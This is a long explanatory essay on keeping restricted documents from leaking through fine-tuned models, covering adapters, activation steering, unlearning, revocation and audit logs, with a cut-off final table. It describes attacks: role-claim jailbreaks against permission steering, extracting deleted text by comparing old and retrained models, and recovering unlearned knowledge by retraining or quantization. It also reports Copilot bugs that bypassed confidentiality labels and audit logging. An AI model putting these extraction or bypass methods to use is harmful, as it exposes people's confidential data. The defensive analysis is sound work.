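Training 16 small models is affordable. At the price worked out earlier for an 8B model and 400 times as much synthetic text as original text, training on each team's 2,500 documents would cost about $800, and rewriting them would cost roughly three times that. Training costs grow with the size of the model, and 16 copies of a very large one would also need 16 times the memory, though many would be idle at any moment. The harder problem is that none of the 16 would be trained on both documents needed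 to explain the diverged run, because the log and the older write-up belong to different teams.

### Adding retrieval to a tuned model

Retrieval can fill some of these gaps because it checks each person's permissions. A and B can both use the model trained on documents 1 to 3, which can then retrieve documents 4 and 5 for A but only document 4 for B. In the invented lab, someone allowed to read both sources could use her own team's model and have it retrieve the other team's write-up.

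When several people take part in an exchange, Bhatt and colleagues apply the all-participants rule to the model as well as to the documents it retrieves. If A and D write something together, the assistant can't use the model trained on documents 1 to 3, because D isn't allowed to read documents 2 and 3. It has to switch to a model that both may use, or to a public model if there is none. When an agent passes part of its work to other models, the lab also has to check that the user may read each model's training documents, because the answer could reveal material from any of them.

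When a user adds a colleague to a private session, switching models may make the assistant noticeably worse at answering questions about the team's code, and the user won't know why. Displaying which model is answering would help. The name should be neutral, because a label such as "low-precision team model" would reveal to the newcomer what the team is working on.

### Leaving the restricted weights out

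The lab doesn't need a complete model for every team. It can keep one shared model and train a small adapter for each permission group. In the most common type, LoRA, the adapter adds a correction to the shared model's weights. If $W$ is one of the shared model's tables of weights and $x$ is the list of numbers entering it, a user $u$ who belongs to the groups $G(u)$ gets

$$Wx + \sum_{g \in G(u)} B_g A_g x,$$

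where $A_g$ and $B_g$ are the two small tables that make up group $g$'s adapter. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. With a LoRA rank of 16, its adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many, so a server can hold hundreds of adapters and attach the right ones for each query.

Training a separate adapter on each group's documents restores the access check that ordinary fine-tuning removes. Before the model runs, a program looks up the user's groups and attaches only their adapters. Without a group's adapter, the model computes exactly what it would have if the lab had never trained on that group's documents. Users may use an adapter only if they may read every document it was trained on, so guests who may read only some of a group's documents have to rely on retrieval instead.

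The guarantee is as strong as the rule, but engineering shortcuts can break it. To save time, a server may merge several adapters into the shared weights, which makes them impossible to remove. It may also reuse intermediate results stored from an earlier query that ran with a colleague's adapter. And if the lab trains the shared model on answers generated with the adapters, the restricted knowledge moves into the weights that everyone uses.

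In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list three designs with separate adapters (AdapterSwap, Permissioned LLMs and AC-LoRA) and argue that such a fixed division works poorly as the number of roles and permission levels grows. The objection is fair, although they are promoting a competing method. In a lab where every project has its own guests and exceptions, the number of distinct access-control lists can approach the number of documents, and an adapter trained on three documents is of little use.

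Adapters may also hold fewer facts, as the attempt to teach Llama 8B the QuALITY documents suggested. Adapters trained separately don't learn how one team's facts bear on another's. For someone entitled to both adapters for the diverged run, the model would have both facts in its weights but would have to connect them while answering, which fine-tuned models do poorly. The adapters' corrections can also interfere with each other when the server adds them together.

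*Removable experts* are a larger version of the same idea. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. A lab could train one expert on each group's documents, with the rest of the model frozen, and leave out the experts that a user isn't entitled to. An expert has far more weights than a typical adapter, so it should hold more facts, but it also takes more memory.

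This works only if the lab trains the experts separately. In an ordinary model of this type, the experts and their shared layers all learn from the same text at the same time, so removing one expert leaves much of what it learned in the others. Similarly, if the router learned from restricted documents, the way it distributes questions could reflect what those documents are about, even after the lab removes the restricted expert.

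### Suppressing what the weights contain

A lab could instead give everyone the same model, trained on all the documents, and try to control what it tells each person. Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China do this by changing the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Both start from the observation that stating a user's permissions in the instructions shifts the activations in a consistent direction, and different permissions produce distinguishable shifts.

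Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this without any training. (This is Zhaopeng Zhang, who had no part in the LeakDojo tests.) They run sample questions for each permission class and average the activations to get an *anchor*, a typical point for that class. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the activations $h$ are from the anchor $c_p$ of the user's own class. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, the system refuses. In between, it adds

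$$\alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j} (c_j - h),$$

where the sum covers the classes that the user doesn't have. The first term pulls the activations toward the user's own anchor, and the second pushes them away from the others. In a toy case with a single number, let $h = 4$, the user's anchor be 2 and one forbidden anchor be 6. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the change is $-1 - 0.2 = -1.2$, which moves the activation to 2.8.

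They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on questions that five departments, such as legal and sales, should each answer differently. Attacks in which users claimed to have another role succeeded about 90% of the time with no permission rules, 28% to 31% with the rules written in the instructions, and 8% to 10% with steering. Steering is a large improvement, but at 9% per attempt, an employee who made 20 independent attempts would still have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

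Their figures for ordinary questions are harder to interpret. Violations fell to 0.5–0.9%, but they were only 2.5–4.7% with no rules. The measure also counts restricted terms in the answers, so it could miss paraphrases, the main worry with a fine-tuned model.

PERMIT, from Sun and colleagues, trains a small correction for each permission level and applies it along the few directions in which permissions change the activations. In one model with 3,584 activations per layer, 13 directions accounted for 80% of this change. The tests used medical and administrative records, with four levels of access for each of four roles. The leak rate in the table is the share of answers that revealed something above the user's level, and F1 measures how well the answers gave the facts the user was allowed to have.

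| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, leaks | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Qwen2.5 7B, leaks | Qwen2.5 7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the instructions | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

When the researchers told Llama to pretend the user was an administrator, PERMIT's leak rate rose from zero to 1.0%. They don't claim a formal guarantee, and they recommend using PERMIT alongside existing access controls.

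We can infer little from these results about a model trained on restricted documents, because the PERMIT tests put the restricted text in the model's input. A lab with a document store could have removed that text with a permission filter, which leaks nothing if the ACLs are right. Steering would be useful in that setting when a single chunk mixes permitted and forbidden details, though a program could often delete the forbidden fields before the chunk reached the model. The anchor method used standard models with no fine-tuning on a company's secrets. Facts that a model has learned thoroughly from hundreds of rewritten documents may be harder to suppress, and neither paper tests this.

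A lab could test whether a model leaks restricted information by inventing 200 results, adding them to the restricted training documents, and asking about them from an account without permission to see those documents. The base model can't know an invented result, so a correct answer would be a leak or a lucky guess. Even if no answer leaked, the true leak rate for similar questions could be as high as about 1.5%. If 400 staff each asked 50 such questions, that rate would produce about 300 leaks.

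Steering also restricts only people who use the model through the lab's own software. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without steering and get everything that every team taught it. A model trained to refuse users without permission has the same weakness, since a thief can train it further until it stops refusing. If the teams' knowledge is stored in separate adapters, a thief who steals only the shared model gets none of it.

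### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

The US Department of Defense faces the same choice with higher stakes. Until 2026, commercial language models on its classified networks could read secret documents and answer questions about them, but did not learn from them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, MIT Technology Review reported in March that the department was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

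The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work, on a copy of each model. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using any classified data, officials planned to measure how well the models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. This is a sensible first step because it would show whether the training was worth the risk while the risk was still small.

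According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the expected gain was more accurate and detailed answers, for instance about situations resembling past events the public never heard of. The argument for teaching a model about a lab's failed experiments is the same. Neither account gives a measurement of the gain.

Engadget also reports an objection from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He worried that if the whole department shared one model, staff could learn things from it that their clearance didn't cover. He worried less about the information becoming public, since only the military would use these models. The original article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, also raised the concern that the plan would bring AI companies into closer contact with classified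 data.

Restricting each model to people with the same clearance wouldn't be enough, because intelligence agencies also divide secrets by need-to-know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and doesn't need to read reports from secret sources in China. If her AI assistant had been trained on both, she could ask it for the sources' real names. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," he told German (2026) in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Raymond's company prepares documents for retrieval, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, who works at a research institute, describes the same dilemma, in which a model trained on enough secrets to be useful has learned too many to be shared.

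In the graph, clearance levels resemble the example of A, B, C and D, where each person may read everything that the next one may, and more. One model can then serve several people fairly well. Need-to-know rules produce groups whose permitted documents overlap very little. If two analysts may each read 1,000 secret reports but have only ten in common, they could share only a model trained on those ten, so in practice they would need two models. The companies that German describes avoid the problem by giving each analyst a separate document library that matches her clearance and task, and by using a model that was not trained on any of those documents.

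It is unclear what became of the plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that military-tuned versions of commercial models had come into use by September 2026. Officials had tried them on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, but Vincent doesn't report what data the companies used to tune them. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that OpenAI's updated agreement with the department also mentions models for particular missions, but large parts of the agreement are redacted.

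Meanwhile, after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use Claude, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, who spoke to Vincent and other reporters. He said relying on any single model had been a mistake because the leading model may change every month. An agency that keeps its secrets in a document library can connect the library to a new model. If it had instead trained Claude on them, it would have to repeat the training on each replacement, with a separate version or adapter for every group that may not see another's files.

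## Withdrawing access and keeping a record of who learned what

The every-document rule settles who may use a model on the day the lab trains it, but permissions keep changing afterwards. Bhatt and colleagues leave this problem for future work. *Revocation* means withdrawing a person's access to a document, or withdrawing the document itself. Three events at the invented lab show what it involves:

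- An engineer who worked on the failed experiment moves to another project and loses access to all of the old project's documents.
- Managers reclassify the write-up of the experiment, which takes it away from ten of its 20 readers.
- A partner company that supplied chips for the experiment ends its contract, and the lab has to delete the write-up.

### Revocation in a document store

When the engineer leaves, an administrator removes her from the project's group, and she loses access to every file that relies on the group. The search index has its own copies of the ACLs, so the lab should run the indexer immediately rather than wait for the nightly run. An agent she started that morning may hold a credential from before the change, and its input may already contain project documents, so the lab has to end the agent's session as well as block new searches.

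When a lab reclassifies a write-up, it must apply the new ACL to every chunk of the write-up and to every summary, cached answer and saved memory that drew on it. The lab can find these only if each one lists its sources.

The assistant also has to apply the new classification. In January 2026, Copilot Chat turned out to be summarising emails labelled "confidential", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The bug affected Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that this happened even where companies had set up labels and data-loss rules. Microsoft replied that nobody saw a message they couldn't already open, according to CPO Magazine. That limits the damage, but companies also use such labels to keep text away from the assistant. Testing only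 the inbox would have missed the bug, so a lab should put a labelled dummy document in every kind of folder and ask the assistant about it.

Deletion is harder because the lab has to remove the text, not just hide it. Engineers can't easily remove one file from a backup, so they usually let backups expire after a fixed period. They also keep a list of deleted documents so they can delete them again if they restore an old backup. A lab can also encrypt each document with a separate key and destroy that key when it deletes the document. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, but any plain text in the search index stays readable.

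| Where a copy may be | What to change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | Group or ACL; for deletion, the file and its old versions | Try to open it from a test account with the new permissions |
| Search index | ACL on every chunk, or the chunks themselves | Search for a distinctive sentence, then look up the document's identifier |
| Embeddings | Copied permissions; for deletion, rebuild the index | Look for the deleted entries in the rebuilt index's files |
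| Cached answers | Delete answers that drew on the document | Repeat an old question from the test account |
| Summaries and saved memories | Recalculate who may read them, or delete them | Search for the document's identifier and its distinctive numbers |
| Open sessions and agents | End them and cancel their credentials | Try to use an old credential |
| Backups | Let them expire, and repeat deletions after a restore | Restore one on a test machine and look for the document |

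OpenAI's data agent illustrates how many copies a real system makes. Xu and colleagues describe the embedded documents, the memories, a cache in the retrieval service, and saved workflows for recurring reports. A daily job also embeds descriptions of tables and information about how people have used them, including past queries, which are easy to overlook. If an old query filters on the codename of a cancelled product, deleting the product's table may leave the codename in the embeddings.

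None of this changes what people already know. The engineer will remember that low-precision runs diverge above $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and she may have notes, downloads or an email to a colleague that mentions it. The lab can remind her of her confidentiality agreement, but the most useful thing it can do is find out what she read. If the logs show that six of the ten excluded readers never opened or retrieved the write-up, the lab probably withdrew it in time for those six and can concentrate on the other four.

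### Options for a trained model

If a model has learned from the write-up, the quickest option is to *cut the person off* from the model. This works well for the engineer who changed projects, because she should no longer have the old team's model anyway. It works less well for the reclassification, because ten people would lose a model over a single document. It doesn't solve the deletion, because everyone who still has the model can ask it about the write-up. *Retiring the model* solves that, but everything it learned from the other documents is lost too.

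The lab can then retrain without the document, starting from a model that never saw it. It has to remove the document from the training corpus, along with all synthetic texts and questions based on it, including any that combine it with other documents. If the lab trained a separate adapter for each group, it can detach the affected adapter immediately and retrain only that one.

Retraining only part of a model to delete data goes back to SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) explains that each sub-model learns from its own subset of the data, called a shard. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the sub-model that learned from it. With 16 equal shards, one deletion takes a sixteenth of the compute of full retraining. Three deletions from randomly chosen shards affect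 $16\,(1 - (15/16)^3) \approx 2.8$ shards on average.

SISA also saves each sub-model at several points during training, so that retraining can restart from the last save before the deleted item. A lab could reduce retraining by training last on the documents whose permissions are most likely to change. But SISA's sub-models were classifiers, which can vote on a label. Getting 16 language models to write one answer together takes about 16 times the computation, and each would have trained on only one shard's facts.

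Retraining a model without the removed texts is safe only if the old model also becomes unavailable. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can compare the two models may learn more about the removed texts than from the old model alone. The researchers gave each model the first half of a removed text and checked whether it produced the exact second half. With Phi-1.5, a small open model, and a standard benchmark collection, the retrained model did so 0.4% of the time and the old model 10.1%. Using both models together raised the rate to 22.4%. With Llama 2 7B, the three figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%.

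Their method looks for words that the old model considered more likely than the new one does. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token, the attack scores the token by

$$\log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}),$$

where $w$ sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference. Suppose the old model continues "the run" with "converged" at 40%, "diverged" at 30% and "crashed" at 30%, and the retrained model gives 50%, 10% and 40%. The old model alone would choose "converged". With $w = 2$, the score for each word is the logarithm of $p_{\text{old}}^2 / p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.32 for "converged", 0.90 for "diverged" and 0.23 for "crashed". The attack therefore picks "diverged", the word that the deleted write-up had taught the old model.

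The attacker needs the beginning of the text and the models' token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. But many engineers at an AI lab can probably load old versions of a model, and Wu and colleagues point out that someone could also have saved the old model's probabilities before its removal. So the lab has to track down saved versions of the model as carefully as copies of the document.

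### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned from certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Developers supply a *forget set*, the material to remove, and usually a *retain set*, which represents what the model should still be able to do. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training updates so that the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set. Another common method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when it processes text from the forget set.

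Both can make a model fail questions about the removed material. To test whether the knowledge is gone, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, unlearned a set of facts from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model on 80% of those facts and asked about the other 20%. They chose the two parts to have as little in common as possible, so training on the 80% should hardly have helped if the unlearning had erased the 20%.

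| Removed knowledge | Original model | After RMU | RMU, then training on other removed facts | After the new method | New method, then the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

With RMU, the training restored 88% of the lost accuracy on dates. Xiao and colleagues explain this by looking at the directions in which the model's activations vary. Unlearning mostly changes a few dominant directions, which many different texts share, so retraining on almost any related text changes them back. By their approximation, the share of the change along direction $k$ that returns after $T$ training steps is

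$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary in that direction and $c$ is a constant. When a dominant direction has recovered 90% of its change, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only about 2%.

The new method therefore leaves the dominant directions out of its calculation. It resisted retraining much better, although a good part of the gain comes from an earlier technique it builds on. Without the new step, accuracy on dates returned to 39.4%. Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining attacks and acknowledge that other attacks, such as jailbreaks, may require additional defences.

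Ordinary training can undo unlearning too. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) used three methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 7B model, lowering its score from 64% to about 30%. Nearly all of the original performance returned after they trained the models for 200 steps on harmless biology papers or on part of the removed material. Training on encyclopaedia text also restored the models unlearned with the two older methods. A lab that keeps training its model on new results could therefore bring back a deleted write-up unintentionally.

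McKinney and colleagues suggest a remedy that takes little compute if the developer controls the model. Their method produces changes to the weights, which the developer can save and reapply after each round of training. This restored part of the unlearning. The saved changes are themselves sensitive, because subtracting them from the unlearned model gives back the original.

Results vary widely in other tests. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that most methods pushed accuracy below 40%, where guessing would score 35%, but accuracy rose back to about 50% after five training passes over similar material. With the paper's own method, it stayed below 40%. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the most favorable result for unlearning. When its model was retrained on two of five removed topics, it correctly answered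 5% of questions about the other three after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In both papers, the researchers tested their own methods, and independent attackers often recover more of the removed knowledge than a method's inventors do.

*BLADE* (2026) describes a newer unlearning method that also becomes less effective after the model is trained for one pass on the forget set. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because any model can learn facts from text it is trained on. A fair test would compare how fast the unlearned model and a model that never saw the text learn the same facts.

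Some attacks need no training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, cites a study in which adding optimised strings of text to a question recovered 54% of the removed knowledge. The survey also warns that a powerful enough attack can produce knowledge the model never had. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined models' activations as well as their answers on three benchmarks, and found that existing methods suppressed the sensitive output but left the knowledge in the activations.

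*Quantization*, a routine step in running a model, can bring back knowledge that unlearning removed. It rounds the weights to fewer possible values so that the model needs less memory. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.53 to 0.48 and the software then rounds to the nearest tenth, both become 0.5 and the change disappears. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its own method with weights rounded to 16 possible values. The score for removed knowledge rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on news articles but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on books. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes quantization among three standard recovery checks. Another check samples the model's answers at random instead of taking only the most likely one, and the third repeats key words in the question. A lab should run such checks on the version of the model that people use.

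These attacks require different levels of access. An employee who has only a chat window can reword questions and ask repeatedly, while a thief who has the weights can also retrain the model and examine its activations.

For a fine-tuned model, unlearning may not save much time over retraining. McKinney and colleagues also used a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to lose 5% of them. This resembles a lab's problem more closely than removing biology from a general model. Answers about the authors the model was supposed to retain scored 0.98 with retraining but 0.61 with unlearning, on a scale where 1 means that all the reference wording reappeared. The most precise version of unlearning took about as long to prepare as retraining on all the authors, although the researchers found quicker versions.

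Unlearning can also reveal that something was removed. When asked about one removed author's genre, the retrained model invented a plausible answer, while the unlearned model repeated fragments of her name. If a lab's model writes fluently about learning rates in general but produces nonsense about those for low-precision training, a curious employee will be able to tell which topic was removed.

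### Three permission changes a day

How often would a lab have to do any of this? Suppose a team's model has 3,000 training documents, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of losing a reader who uses the model. That makes three changes a day on average, and the chance of a day with none is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

Under the every-document rule, each time someone loses access to a document, the lab must either remove that person's access to the model or retrain the model without the document. If the lab only removes users, the model soon has few left. In a team of 25, if each change affects a random member, about $25 \times (24/25)^{30} \approx 7$ people still have access after ten days (30 changes).

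If the lab retrains instead, it keeps the users but loses three documents a day and pays for the training. At the earlier prices for an 8B model, one run on 3,000 documents costs about $960, or $350,000 a year if the lab does it every night. For 16 such teams, that comes to $5.6 million a year. Each run would use 32 H100 chips for about ten hours, and a model 100 times as large would need 100 times the computation. The affected people would still have to stop using the model from the time of the change until the run ends.

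The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that documents change independently. The engineer who moved to another project may have lost 300 of these documents at once. If all changes happened like that, the same average of three a day would mean one event every 100 days, and 99% of days would have none. The lab wouldn't need to retrain after such an event, because she should lose the model and everyone else could keep it. Changes to single documents cause more trouble, such as when managers took the write-up away from ten people. If those ten used a model trained on 3,000 documents, they would lose the model even though they could still read 2,999 of them.

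A lab can find its own rate by counting how many of last year's recorded permission changes would have affected a proposed training corpus. Changes that add readers don't count, since they never break the rule.

The lab can also choose documents whose permissions rarely change. Permissions probably settle once a project is over. If the daily chance that an old document loses a reader is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, a set of 3,000 will have such a loss about once every 33 days. Documents that everyone at the lab may read are even safer, because the people who lose access are mostly those who leave the company, and they lose their logins anyway. The lab should leave out anything with a scheduled deletion date, however old it is.

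This makes the every-document rule practical, but the model then learns only the least secret part of what the lab knows. Its training would leave out the log and write-up of last month's run, but retrieval can supply both to people allowed to read them. Old logs may still teach the model know-how, since an engineer's way of diagnosing a failure goes out of date more slowly than the settings she used.

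### What each route can record

With retrieval, the search service can log who made each request, which agent acted for them, the query, the version of each chunk it fetched, the ACL that allowed it, and the sources the answer linked to. The lab can then find out in one search who has received text from the write-up since March.

A fetched document may not have shaped the answer, though. If the search returns 20 chunks and the answer cites two, the model may have ignored the other 18 or taken the decisive hint from one of them without citing it. An investigator can rerun the question without one of the chunks and see whether the answer changes. Testing all 20 chunks takes 20 more runs, and the test fails if two chunks contain the same fact, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. When deciding who may have learned a secret, the lab should therefore count every fetched chunk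 that mentions it.

Xu and colleagues write that OpenAI's data agent summarizes its assumptions and steps with each answer and links to the results of its database queries. This helps users check an answer, but a model's summary can be incomplete. A lab that wants to rely on such records later should also log the searches and queries themselves.

Fine-tuning leaves a list of the training documents and a history of who asked the model what, but nothing connects an answer to a specific document. If the team's 25 members use the model, the lab has to assume that any of them could have learned something from any of the 3,000 documents.

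*Training data attribution* tries to supply the missing connection. One family of methods, influence functions, estimates how much an answer $a$ would change if document $d$ had not been in the training data:

$$\text{influence}(d, a) \approx g_a^{\top}\, G^{-1} g_d.$$

Here $g_d$ is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and $g_a$ is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The score is high if the two point the same way. Some changes to the weights affect the model's behaviour far more than others, and the matrix $G$ corrects for this. McKinney and colleagues use the same mathematics for unlearning, and they warn that the approximation's error for a neural network is usually unknown.

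Calculating $g_d$ for every document takes about as much computation as one pass of training, unless the lab saved compressed versions earlier. If the lab rewrote each document hundreds of times, it has to add up the scores of all the rewrites. An answer about diverging runs may also come from public papers that the base model learned from. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a document, but it would be poor evidence for accusing anybody.

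Simpler checks work in special cases. Searching the training corpus for long runs of words from the answer will find copied text but not paraphrases. If the lab uses a separate adapter for each team, it can ask the question again, detaching one adapter at a time. If the answer disappears without one team's adapter, the knowledge probably came from that team's documents, though this doesn't show which ones.

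### Logs with missing entries

A retrieval log is useful only if it is complete, and Microsoft 365 Copilot's was not. In July 2025, Zack Korman, the technology chief of a software startup according to heise online's *AI assistant*, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving a record. He described the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The log normally showed that Copilot had opened the file for the user, but the entry was empty if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file. An employee who planned to join a competitor could have used this to learn what was in a project's files without the log showing which ones.

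Korman came across the flaw while trying to produce log entries to test a feature of his company's product, so ordinary users had probably caused the same gaps by accident. Another security researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the problem a year earlier. According to Pistachio, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it in August, but told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records the case in a public database of AI incidents.

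In Korman's account, the record of access failed, apparently because it depended on whether the answer contained a link. The account doesn't describe anyone reading a file they had no permission to open. A lab can avoid the logging failure by having the search service write the log entry before it releases any text to the model, so that nothing the user asks for afterwards can affect the entry.

The record of who changed an assistant's settings can also be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in August 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents did not log four kinds of change. Someone with editing rights could open an agent to anonymous users, turn off the recording of its conversations, publish it and then question it from outside. The company's security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversations.

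Microsoft fixed all four by October. When Datadog Security Labs retested in November, two were missing again, and they were still unreliable in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. One successful test after a repair is not enough. A lab could run a daily script that retrieves a few dummy documents in different ways and changes a setting on a test agent, then checks the next day that every action is in the log.

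### Tracing a leak

Suppose a competitor's engineer warns at a conference that low-precision runs diverge above $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Twenty people are allowed to read the lab's write-up of this finding. The retrieval log shows that nine of them received parts of it through the assistant, and the file system's log shows that two others opened the original. That leaves 11 possible sources, and if the competitor changed its own settings in May, the access dates may rule out more.

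But the list will miss people if the lab's logs don't cover saved memories and cached answers. An employee who received the finding from a global memory never opened the write-up, so he won't appear in its access records. Each log entry for a memory or cached answer should therefore include the documents that the memory or answer drew on. The competitor may also have discovered the limit by itself, since anyone who trains at low precision can run into it. The log can show who had the information, but investigators need other evidence that someone passed it on.

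If the lab fine-tuned a model on the write-up, investigators can search every user's questions and the model's answers. As long as the lab saved the answers, that search could find the person who asked about low-precision learning rates, but it wouldn't cover what a thief asked a stolen copy.

These logs are also sensitive. A query such as "does low precision explain the divergence at $3 \times 10^{-4}$?" contains most of the secret, and a list of who is suddenly reading about which subject reveals the lab's plans. If the log stores 5,000 tokens of retrieved text for each of the invented lab's 20,000 daily searches, it grows by about 400 megabytes a day. Within months it could contain much of the document store, without the permission filter that protects the originals. It would also keep the text of the write-up after the lab had deleted it everywhere else.

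The lab can log document identifiers and version numbers instead of the retrieved text and still establish who received what. Investigators need the wording of queries and answers, so the lab has to store that text and give it more protection. It could encrypt the text, delete it after a fixed period, and require two people to approve each search. It should record those searches in a separate log that the investigators can't edit. A lab that wants to use its logs as training data has a reason to keep everything for longer, which works against these precautions.

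## Keeping retrieved secrets out of later training

A lab that saves its assistant's transcripts will probably want to train on them, because they record thousands of real research problems, often with a solution and some sign of whether it worked. But the transcripts also contain text from restricted documents, so training on them can put secrets into the next model's weights, even if the lab deliberately kept those secrets in a document store.

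### From a write-up to the next model

Suppose one of the four people allowed to read both the log of the diverged run and the older write-up asks the assistant what went wrong. The permission filter lets the assistant retrieve both documents. The assistant answers that the team restarted the run at a learning rate above $3 \times 10^{-4}$, where low-precision runs diverge. She marks the answer as helpful, and the lab saves the transcript.

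A month later, an engineer collects training examples for the next model. He picks sessions that users rated highly and keeps only the questions and answers, because the retrieved passages are long. The write-up's ACL is still in the search index, but his training file doesn't include it. All 400 staff get the new model, and the lab's customers may get it later. Anyone who asks it which learning rates to avoid may get the finding without a search or a permission check.

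Reinforcement learning can also train a secret into the model, as imitating good sessions can. The lab might turn the diverged run into a practice task and reward the model for finding the cause. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The grading program needs the right answer, so the secret is part of the task even if the model can't retrieve the write-up. If the model can retrieve it, stating the cause from memory earns the same reward as searching first, or a higher one if the lab penalises slow work.

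Preference ratings can also leak a secret. People who know the project will prefer whichever of two answers has the right learning rate. Labs often use such ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people will prefer and then helps train other models. A reward model that has learned to favour $3 \times 10^{-4}$ can pass the number on to those models even if no one copies a transcript into their training data.

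Labs also build tests from real work, as Anthropic did with its 129 moments from research sessions. Testing a model doesn't change its weights. Developers do use test scores to choose between versions of a model, but choosing the best of 64 versions conveys at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits about the test. Copying the questions and answers into a training set is a bigger problem, as is writing practice tasks modelled on the ones the model failed.

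### Context distillation, on purpose and by accident

*Context distillation* trains a model to answer without a document as it answered with the document in its input. Let $q$ be a question, $d$ a document and $a$ an answer of $N$ tokens. A teacher model with fixed weights reads the document and the question, while the student reads only the question. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid d, q, a_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, a_{<i})\bigr),$$

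where $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $p_\theta$ for the student's, and $a_{<i}$ is the answer up to token $i$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. Suppose the teacher gives "diverged" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 2%, with the rest on one other word. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.98) \approx 3.2$. Training moves the student toward 90%, although it never sees the document.

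The engineer who deleted the retrieved passages did much the same thing. The assistant wrote the saved answer with the document in its input, so the answer is a sample from $p(a \mid d, q)$. Ordinary training makes that answer more likely given the question alone, by lowering $-\log p_\theta(a \mid q)$. Averaged over the answers that the assistant might have written, this quantity is

$$H + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid d, q) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\bigr).$$

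$H$ is the assistant's own uncertainty about what to write, which training the new model can't change. Training can therefore lower the average only by reducing the divergence, as context distillation does. But the saved answer contains just one token at each position, while the teacher in context distillation supplies a probability for every possible token, so learning is slower in the accidental version.

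Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, used the method deliberately to teach models facts. They had a model write questions and answers on four collections of about 200 texts each, then compared context distillation with retrieval and with plain training on the answers. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, answered new questions correctly.

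| Condition | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
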